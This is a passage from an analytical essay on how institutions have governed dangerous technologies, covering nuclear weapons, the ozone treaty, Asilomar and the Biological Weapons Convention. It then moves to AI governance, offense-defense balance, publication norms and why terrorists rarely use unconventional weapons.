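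In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) compared five large cases, including the ozone layer, the Rhine and Atlantic bluefin tuna. They found support for clear boundaries, monitoring, penalties, rules that fit the conditions, and ways to settle disputes. They found no support for the idea that monitors must answer to the users, and they thought scientists and campaigning organisations mattered more in these cases than in villages. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) concluded that most of the design principles, with some changes, apply to global resources and even to the risks of new technologies.

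Rival states probably find monitoring the hardest condition to meet. Villagers can count a neighbour's cows from the road, whereas a government can hide a laboratory and may suspect that foreign inspectors are spies.

### Nuclear weapons

On 21 March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters that he feared a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. Four countries had the bomb at the time, and nine have it now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them.

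Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to make the future sound alarming, and the treaty shouldn't get all the credit for the difference between his figure and today's. In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman attributes the small number of countries with nuclear weapons to governments' own decisions and a system that verifies them. Several governments had good reasons not to build the weapons. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection, which was much cheaper than building an arsenal. American pressure also helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

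The physics of nuclear weapons also helped limit their spread. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide completely. Inspectors still missed most of Iraq's programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The institutions that manage existing weapons have a more worrying record. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In November 1979 a training exercise ran by mistake on the American warning system and displayed a massive Soviet attack. The checking procedure worked, and officers found no sign of an attack on the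 satellites and radars. But when the Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile launch four years later, Stanislav Petrov had to rely largely on his own judgement.

The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 doesn't show that the yearly risk is small. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the world would still have about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45).

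### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1974. The United States banned most CFC spray cans four years later, but manufacturers resisted wider controls. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century, and later amendments replaced this with an almost complete ban by 1996.

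It took 13 years to get from the warning to the treaty and 22 to phase out CFCs in rich countries. United Nations scientific assessors expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. That is slow, but the damage was reversible and the treaty has worked.

Very little of this required goodwill towards strangers. The American government estimated that Americans would gain far more from avoiding skin cancer than the cuts would cost them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could sell the replacements and had a reason to want rules that also bound its foreign competitors. Members couldn't trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The treaty lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds every member. This partly avoids the problem of holdouts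 that Ostrom and her colleagues describe, although in practice members usually decide by consensus.

Some producers cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the violation without inspecting factories because they could measure the gas in the air.

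### Asilomar

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to splice genes from one organism into bacteria. The following year the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. For some experiments, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines in June 1976.

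Recombinant DNA research had rules within three years of the technique's invention, which is fast, and no known outbreak has come from it. But the hazards turned out to be smaller than many people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. Scientists at Asilomar showed that they could pause and agree on precautions quickly, but we can't tell from their example whether those precautions would have contained something more dangerous.

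The participants also had an easier task than diplomats do. Few laboratories could do the experiments, researchers wanted to publish their results, and those who ignored the guidelines could lose their grants. Private companies, which the guidelines didn't bind, were only beginning to take an interest. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

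The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, about 40 years after governments began the first large germ-weapons programmes, and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,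 defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

The United States had destroyed its own germ weapons by 1973. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, American restraint did little to reassure anyone in Moscow. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspections would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets.

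Hume wrote that if our only security is the goodwill of our rulers, "we shall have no security at all".

### Why some of these agreements worked

| Case | Time from danger or warning to main rules | Few producers? | Violations easy to see? | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 to 1968: 23 years | Yes | Often | An ally's protection | Nine nuclear states, and several near-accidents |
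| Ozone layer | 1974 to 1987: 13 years | Yes | Yes | Other chemicals | CFCs almost eliminated |
| Gene splicing | 1973 to 1976: 3 years | Yes, at first | Often | Weakened bacteria | No known outbreak, from a smaller hazard than feared |
| Biological weapons | 1930s to 1972: about 40 years | No | No | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | A secret Soviet programme lasting about 20 years |

Substitutes help, but they didn't prevent cheating in these cases. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and built biological ones anyway. The illegal producers of CFC-11 could have used other chemicals. The CFC-11 cheating was easier to expose. Scientists noticed it within about six years and could tell where much of the gas came from, while foreign governments struggled for two decades to prove what was happening in Soviet laboratories.

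Being able to measure a harm isn't enough to stop it either. Governments know fairly well how much carbon dioxide each country emits. They agreed on a climate convention in 1992, but annual emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. Nearly everyone produces carbon dioxide, and for most of that period the substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive.

Four cases are too few to say how much each factor matters, especially as the factors tend to occur together. The dangers also differed, since an uncontrolled weapon that a rival might use is a different problem from an uncontrolled refrigerant that harms its own users. But the successes depended much more on these practical factors than on unusual kindness, which is a point in favour of Hume, Madison and Kant.

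### The people who run the institutions

One objection is that the people who design and run institutions have the same dispositions as everyone else. Persson and Savulescu have doubts about democracy partly because the voters who choose governments have the same failings those governments are supposed to correct.

A common way for institutions to fail is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery. Suppose a safety rule would cost one company $100 million and save 100 million people $2 each. The public would gain twice as much as the company lost, but the company has a good reason to hire lobbyists and hardly anyone will spend a day defending $2, so the regulator will hear mostly from the company.

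In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier defines hacking broadly, to include finding loopholes in laws as well as in software. He argues that the rich and powerful are very good at it and use their power to stop anyone from closing the loopholes. His examples include tax avoidance and the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Madison expected rival interests to check each other, but that check becomes weaker if some of the rivals can rewrite the rules.

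Schneier also objects that eighteenth-century governments suited the tools of their time. They mostly let people act first and punished them later, which made sense when one person could do only limited damage. Modern governments already require a regulator's approval before an airline can fly a new kind of aircraft, and drug companies face similar rules. But Schneier doubts that such rules will be enough when many people can do as much damage as a pilot, or much more.

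Aviation shows how regulatory capture can weaken a system of prior approval. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing played down a new flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and Congress tightened the certification rules. These corrections were possible only because the aviation system could survive two crashes.

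The main weakness in relying on institutions to govern the most dangerous technologies is that learning from failure takes time and requires somebody to survive the mistake. Institutions can do better than the imperfect people who run them, as with the ozone treaty, and courts, elections and a free press all find mistakes that the original designers missed. But a government can't wait for an engineered pandemic to find out whether its rules work.

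In a *Just Security* article written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Chesterman identifies three obstacles to governing AI. First, power has moved from governments to companies. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Second, most states fear that strict rules would drive innovation abroad. Third, the international bodies that might solve that problem are weak, as their record on climate change suggests. None of these obstacles depends on malice. Chesterman thinks governments will have to change these incentives or wait for a crisis to make the need for regulation clearer.

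He had earlier proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members of the new agency would share the benefits of AI and promise not to turn it into a weapon. The nuclear precedent gives some reason for hope, but it depended heavily on nuclear material being difficult to make.

### A technology that is cheap to copy

Unlike enriched uranium or CFCs, a pathogen can reproduce, and the information needed to make one is even easier to copy. Since the 1980s, the world's official stocks of smallpox virus have been in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made a related virus, horsepox, from pieces of DNA ordered by post, for about $100,000. Locking up the smallpox samples is still useful because making such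 a virus takes real skill, but it gives much less protection than it did when the samples were the only source.

Published software, such as an open-weight model, is even harder to contain. Copying it leaves no waste and needs no special building. Anyone with a copy is a possible producer, and violations can happen on a private computer. It therefore most resembles biological weapons, the case that went worst of the four. A treaty could ban a dangerous program, but without a way to detect it, governments would again be relying on goodwill.

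Like nuclear weapons, the most capable AI models are hard to build in secret. Training them takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and large data centres that are difficult to hide. Chesterman notes that governments could regulate this hardware because inspectors can examine it, and the United States already limits sales of advanced chips to China. Institutions like those that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons might therefore work for AI training, provided the companies they oversee don't capture them.

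Institutions would have to do most of their work before anyone released or stole a model's weights, and falling computing costs would gradually make hardware inspections less useful. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for a technology like CFCs, for which institutions have made up nearly the whole shortfall. It is much stronger for dangerous information, which existing institutions can keep scarce for a while but can't take back.

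## Why might people who mean harm gain more than others?

Information that nobody can take back is most worrying when someone wants to use it to hurt people. The bad-actor claim is that a new tool increases what such a person can do more than it increases what others can do, and its meaning depends on who the others are.

If "others" means the intended victims and the people protecting them, the claim is about the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb the attack. If "others" means more skilled attackers, the claim is that new tools help amateurs most. For example, a chemistry manual might help an unskilled poisoner a great deal but not help a government laboratory at all.

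A tool can favour attackers without favouring amateurs. Stealth aircraft made it easier for an air force to get past enemy radar, but only a few rich governments could build them. Conversely, software that finds security flaws might turn thousands of amateurs into competent hackers and still make computers safer, if software companies use it first to fix their own programs.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that published research most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Amateurs who can't follow a paper gain nothing from it, and a first-rate laboratory may already have known the result. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps attackers who were nearly skilled enough to reach it themselves.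 Amateurs gain most from tools that others have made easy to use, such as finished computer code, which helps people who could never have written it, and trained AI models, which help people who couldn't have paid to train one.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, claim that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Most people with a car could kill several pedestrians on any day. Very few ever get the chance to save as many lives, because other people would first have to be in danger and the driver would have to be in a position to help. They compare a human life to a house of cards, because removing one card is enough to bring the house down, while keeping it up requires nearly all the cards to stay in place.

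The philosopher John Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". He gave the counterexample of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped to overpower a man trying to blow up an airliner in 2009. Persson and Savulescu reply that chances to save lives like this are rare and that rescuers can't create them at will, while most people could kill somebody whenever they liked. Harris also pointed to vaccines, which keep saving lives indefinitely. Persson and Savulescu answer that the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox had to reach every country and took ten years, from 1967 to 1977. They estimate very roughly that it saved 300 million lives, the number the disease had killed during the century, and that a deliberate release of the virus could kill as many much faster.

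Harris has a better case here than Persson and Savulescu allow. Smallpox killed three hundred million people in a century, an average of three million a year. If it had continued at that rate, it would have killed nearly 150 million more by now. Eradication keeps saving lives every year, long after an epidemic would have ended. Persson and Savulescu's fallback is that even if protecting people from smallpox were as easy as infecting them, a killer could choose another method that was harder to block. That is true, and it is a better argument than the comparison of speeds, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while defenders have to think about all of them.

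They also argue that killing someone does more harm than saving the same person does good. A murderer takes away the victim's whole future, while a rescuer, in their view, provides only one of the countless conditions that future depends on and so can't claim credit for all of it. But they define benefiting people as making them better off than they would have been otherwise. By that definition, a swimmer who rescues a drowning child gives the child the rest of its life, which is what a murderer would have taken. The asymmetry does hold for what they call Ultimate Harm, the permanent end of all worthwhile life on Earth. Somebody might be able to cause that, but nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

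The main problem with using this asymmetry to support the bad-actor claim is that it is so old. Stabbing a man was already easier than healing the wound when knives were made of flint. The bad-actor claim is about what new tools add, and for most of history they have added more to protection than to harm. There are about a thousand times as many people as there were ten thousand years ago, and they live much longer. Persson and Savulescu themselves give part of the explanation when they note that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs, who hold hundreds of lives in their hands, from abusing their position. The asymmetry is a reason to worry about how much damage a single failure could do, but we can't infer from it whether the next invention will make failure more likely.

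### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Even when harm is easy to do, someone has to want to do it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom assumes that a large enough population will always include such a person. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

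Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need materials that are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that world, Szilard could persuade his colleagues to keep quiet only by telling them the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. After the first explosions, the police might try to confiscate every battery and pane of glass, but many cities would already have been destroyed. Bostrom calls this case "easy nukes" and points out that nobody in 1933 knew the real world would be different.

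Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve global problems that need cooperation. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

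The more damage an attack does, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could use that year to make a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would need to succeed.

Only some of the civilization-destroying technologies that Bostrom calls "black balls" involve people who want to cause such destruction, his "apocalyptic residual." A weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first would tempt ordinary governments. A much worse version of global warming would come from billions of people driving to work, and a physics experiment might go wrong without anyone intending harm. The world could therefore be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense even if people who mean harm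 did not gain more than others.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson was an early sceptic, and the argument has weak points. The hypothesis includes the words "at some point" but no date. If the chance of drawing a black ball were one in 10,000 each year, it would take almost 7,000 years for the total chance to reach one half. The urn is also a misleading picture because inventions, unlike balls, affect one another. A new virus is much less dangerous to a civilisation that can already make vaccines quickly. Bostrom allows for this by saying that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, but then the order in which inventions arrive matters as much as what is in the urn.

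The hypothesis's escape clause, which exempts a world that leaves the default condition, causes more difficulty. A government would change its police methods once its cities started to explode, so the world would begin to leave the default condition as soon as the danger was obvious. If any sufficient response counts as leaving it, the hypothesis is little more than the claim that civilisation will be devastated unless it does enough to prevent this. Bostrom's easy nukes are frightening because governments would respond only after the explosions. Whether a real technology would also cause destruction before governments responded depends on how many people could use it and how many of them would want to.

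### How many people have both the motive and the means?

Suppose one person in ten million wants to commit mass murder on a huge scale. In a population of eight billion, that would be 800 people. The rate is invented because nobody knows the real one, but it helps show which assumptions matter.

Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people want to cause a particular kind of harm, and that one person in 100,000 has the skill and resources to do it. If ability is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 800 divided by 100,000, or 0.008, so there is a little under a 1 per cent chance that even one such person exists. Now suppose that a new tool gives the same ability to one person in 100, while the number of people with the motive stays at 800. The expected number with both rises to 8, and there is almost certainly at least one.

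But ability may be related to motive. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, because they wouldn't require the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up Joy's argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which suggests that the same person has tended not to have both the ability and the motive to cause such destruction. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. Such people rarely turn to murder, though the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski did. Disturbed loners who want to kill thousands of people usually lack the ability to do it.

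Amodei fears that AI will end this separation by giving the loner the virologist's abilities. He mainly imagines something like technical support, in which a patient expert answers questions for weeks or months and works out what has gone wrong at each step. He is less concerned with facts that the loner could look up.

The whole calculation fits in one line:

expected number = N × m × a × c × (1 − d)

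N is the population, m is the share of people with the motive, and a is the share with the ability. The factor c is 1 if motive and ability are unrelated, and 0.1 if people with the motive are only a tenth as likely as others to have the ability. The share of would-be killers whom the police catch in time is d. The table gives the results for 800 people with the motive.

| | Ability held by 1 in 100,000 | Ability held by 1 in 100 |
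|---|---|---|
| Motive and ability unrelated | 0.008 | 8 |
| People with the motive a tenth as likely to have the ability | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated, but police catch nine in ten | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| A tenth as likely, and police catch nine in ten | 0.00008 | 0.08 |

A tool that both spread the ability and broke its link with motive would raise the figure ten thousand times, from 0.0008 to 8. Breaking the link accounts for a factor of ten, and the larger number of people with the ability accounts for a factor of a thousand. Amodei stresses the broken link, which would be right if people with the motive had been a thousand times less likely to have the skills. If the difference was much smaller, the spread of the ability matters far more.

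The police would have to stop almost every would-be killer to make up for this. If they caught nine in ten, the expected number would fall from 8 to 0.8, which still leaves a 55 per cent chance that at least one gets through. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, they would have to catch about 999 in every 1,000. Their job would also be harder than before. A government can run background checks on 80,000 specialists, many of whom work in laboratories with locked doors and lists of staff, but not on 80 million people who have only a piece of software in common.

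The model leaves a lot out. It counts people at one time, but the danger builds up as new people replace them. It assumes one person must have both the motive and the skill, although a cult with money can recruit chemists. It also treats wanting to kill millions as enough to make someone try.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is to this last assumption, and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A plague could infect the person who releases it, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and can't easily single out the victims they hate. Someone disturbed enough to want it may also lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with expert help. If each of the eight had only a 1 in 100 chance of persisting, the expected number would fall to 0.08.

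Amodei replies that this is weak protection, because motives change and some terrorists are disciplined people who plan for years. An attack that could kill millions also needs to happen only once. He would bet against anyone trying it as soon as it becomes possible, but he thinks the risk over several years is serious. Amodei sells the kind of product he is warning about and favours rules that would bind his competitors, so readers may reasonably want other evidence of how much help AI gives. His reply about motives doesn't depend on that evidence, but it does depend on what share of angry people would see such a project through, which nobody has measured. Lowering that share by a factor of 100 turns near-certainty into a fairly small risk.

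### Who gets new tools first?

Even if a tool is equally useful to attackers and defenders, one side may start using it earlier. Schneier argued in *Liars and Outliers* (2012) that attackers usually do, because they avoid the purchasing and training that slow down hospitals and banks. The police may also have to wait for a change in the law.

Suppose that criminals adopt each new tool after six months and defenders adopt it after three years. Criminals then have two and a half years to exploit each one. If a useful tool appears every year, defenders are always two or three tools behind, even though they eventually adopt everything. The delay doesn't grow, so society can live with it as long as the damage done in two and a half years is bearable. Online fraud has long followed this pattern. Banks lose money to each new trick, find a way to counter it and pass the cost on to their customers.

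Schneier thinks society has usually won in the end because criminals couldn't do enough damage in the meantime to bring it down. He worries that this will change as tools become more powerful, which is also a problem for laws that punish people only after the harm is done.

Who adopts a tool first also varies more than the argument suggests. Alec Jeffreys discovered DNA profiling in 1984, and two years later the English police used it in a murder inquiry, where it first cleared a man who had falsely confessed. The technique was useful to investigators but not to murderers. Expensive tools tend to reach governments and large companies first, and a tool that depends on records of millions of people is of little use to anyone without them. Attackers move first mainly with tools that are cheap, work straight away and don't need anyone's permission. A chatbot that writes convincing letters has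 all three qualities, as does much other software.

### What happens when both sides improve?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that a tool making everyone twice as effective would usually shift the balance between attack and defence. They argue that in several kinds of conflict, growth on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

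Garfinkel and Dafoe start with the example of walls. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the shorter one. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern frontier but didn't extend the line along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would probably have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

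Their model of hacking makes the pattern exact. Suppose that a program has N flaws that nobody knows about. Attackers and defenders both search for them at random, each unit of effort finds one, and defenders repair whatever they find. If attackers put in effort A and defenders effort D, with neither more than N, the expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is

S = A × (1 − D/N)

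If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10, they will mostly find different ones, and the attackers can expect to have 9 that the defenders have missed. If each side finds 50, the attackers can expect to have 25 that the defenders have missed. That number falls to 9 if each side finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. A tool that improves everyone's search therefore makes computers less safe until each side can find half of the flaws, and safer after that.

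A lone attacker doesn't match the defenders' effort, so what matters is the least effort he needs. To expect one usable flaw, he needs effort A = N/(N − D), where N is the total number of flaws and D is the number the defenders have found. When the defenders have found 50 of 100 flaws, he needs only 2 units of effort, a twenty-fifth of theirs. When they have found 90 he needs 10, and when they have found 99 he needs 100, slightly more than they do. Defenders therefore get very little protection from doing a fairly good job. This is the model's strongest support for the claim that people who mean harm gain more than others, but their advantage disappears abruptly when the defence is nearly complete.

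The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. In practice they add them all the time, and many people put off installing repairs. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the long run favours defenders only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear, a possibility Schneier took seriously in a 2018 article. Even in the short run, defenders benefit if both sides use the same automatic tools, because both will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw the defenders have found is of no use to anyone else.

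This pattern occurs whenever four conditions hold. First, a defender who fully covers a weak point can stop an attack there. Second, with enough spending, the defender can cover every weak point. Third, lower spending leaves some points exposed. Fourth, the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but succeeds to some degree if it succeeds at any of them.

Missiles don't meet the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, then on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. The ship can't solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Adding weapons on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker until enough missiles get through to sink the ship.

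Garfinkel and Dafoe leave terrorism and pathogens to later work, but their conditions give some idea of what to expect. A city can't guard every bus and market, so attacks on crowds resemble missile attacks more than attacks on software. A vaccine protects against one disease, and an attacker may pick another. Amodei points out that a disease spreads on its own, while somebody has to organise testing, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. He thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up in computing than in biology. Cleaner indoor air might change that, because it would work against many airborne diseases at once, including new ones.

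A larger advantage for attackers isn't always worse for the people involved. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states in which a moderate advantage does the most damage, because the states need large arsenals to deter each other and the wars they do fight are big. When attack is very easy, war is more likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. This finding about states offers no reassurance about the apocalyptic residual, who can't be deterred and don't want to limit the destruction.

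### When does publishing knowledge help defenders?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Drawing on computer security, critics argued that attackers would soon build their own version and that defenders needed the model to prepare. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

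Shevlane and Dafoe think the critics were wrong to borrow their argument from software security. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, at least if the company hears about it first. Programmers can usually write a repair within weeks. The repair removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically. Attackers could well have found the flaw anyway, so secrecy wouldn't have protected anyone for long.

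In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publication is normal.

Knowledge of nuclear weapons is even less useful for defence than knowledge of software. If scientists in the 1960s had published everything they knew about enriching uranium, India and Pakistan could each have learned sooner how to destroy the other's cities, but neither could have used a centrifuge design to build a better bunker. Some research on viruses has the same drawback, because some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine.

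Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses that are hard to fix, as flaws in physical locks are. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone and get money out of his company. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no software update can change. If people learned to distrust every call, they would distrust the genuine ones too. Software that detects artificial voices might have to listen to everyone's conversations, and forgers could train their own systems to fool it.

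Large technology companies often have to defend against this kind of misuse, and they employ many of the best researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this makes publication riskier, because if the defenders would probably have made a discovery themselves, publishing it mostly informs people who wouldn't have. They conclude, tentatively, that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

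Their framework considers only security, and they say that the other benefits of open science may matter more. Its conclusions also depend on how an AI model is used. Programmers can repair the software flaws a model finds, so wide access may help defenders a good deal, but there may be no repair when a model imitates voices or helps to make a pathogen. People who say that open AI models favour attackers, or defenders, without naming the use are probably generalising from the field they know best.

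### Rulers who mean harm

The 800 people in the arithmetic have a motive but mostly lack the means, whereas a ruler already has an army. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history, and that such people could do even more harm with advanced technology. They have in mind the traits psychologists call the dark tetrad, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* lists as narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. Most people have these traits to a small degree, but Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for the few who would, for example, kill former friends just to secure their own power.

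They also think that malevolent people often rise to power. If so, people with the motive to do harm are more likely to have the ability, the reverse of what Amodei describes for biologists. If one adult in 100 is malevolent in this sense, chance alone would put about two among the world's roughly 200 national leaders. If ruthlessness made such people five times as likely to reach the top, there would be about ten. New tools don't have to spread to millions of people to reach these leaders, because governments are among the first customers.

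This is hard to test against history. Stalin never took a personality test, and it would be circular to infer a leader's malevolence from his crimes and then use it to explain them. Leaders can also kill on an enormous scale without enjoying it. Tens of millions of people starved in China after 1958 because of Mao's economic policies, and indifference and false reports from frightened officials explain much of that disaster. Personality is probably one cause among several, and it matters most where nobody can refuse a leader's orders.

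Refusing orders has sometimes worked. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. But people obey more often than one might hope. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his roughly 500 men that they could be excused from shooting the Jews of Józefów, but only about a dozen stepped forward at once.

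Amodei argues that AI could remove even this weak check. Autocrats now need people to carry out what they order, and many people would refuse some orders. Armed drones and automatic surveillance could replace those people. If a massacre needs the cooperation of ten commanders, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If machines reduce the number of commanders needed to one, the chance rises to 90 per cent, even though the ruler and the commanders are no worse than before.

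For this reason, Amodei worries more about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize or keep power than about lone killers, and his warning includes democratic governments. Russell similarly thought that science would mainly serve the people who already ruled.

To catch 999 of every 1,000 would-be mass killers, a state would need to know a great deal about what everyone is doing in private. A malevolent ruler could use the same knowledge to find every opponent before they could organise. A tool that strengthens states against individuals therefore makes would-be mass killers less dangerous and malevolent rulers more dangerous. Its overall effect depends on how well courts, elections and rival officials can still restrain the people who control it.

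## What do past attacks and crimes show?

Criminals have gained from some of the past century's advances in chemistry, biology and computing, especially the internet, but most terrorists have hardly tried to use the rest. If people who mean harm gain more from new tools than everyone else does, both groups should have gained a great deal from these advances.

### Why terrorists keep to guns and bombs

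The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland maintain, lists attacks around the world since 1970. *Breaking taboos* (2023) counts 181,691 incidents in the database up to 2017. Only 433 of them, or 0.24 per cent, involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About three-quarters of the attacks in the database involved explosives or guns, and the average attack killed about two people.

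Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* describes two problems with these figures. People disagree about what counts as terrorism, and several organisations have collected the data in turn, so a change of collector can look like a trend. But the recorded share is a quarter of one per cent, and errors of this kind could not plausibly be big enough for the true share to be large.

*Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2019) explains a group's choice of weapons mainly by its size and goals. Size matters because every extra kind of weapon needs people who can use it. *Rifling Through Terrorists' Arsenal*, which examined 5,000 attacks, found that some groups still keep many kinds of weapon, while others rely on a few that suit many targets. Goals matter because many groups want recruits, money or a place in negotiations, and poisoning a city would deprive them of all three.

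Terrorists also favor reliable weapons. The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism* describes a long-standing "operational conservatism", in which even fanatical groups prefer a modest result they can count on. Suppose a bombing succeeds eight times in ten and kills five people when it does, for an average of four deaths per attempt. A poison attack that would kill 100 people but succeeds only once in 50 attempts averages two. The poison attack also takes longer to prepare, which gives the police more time to find the group, so a group that wants to kill would choose the bomb.

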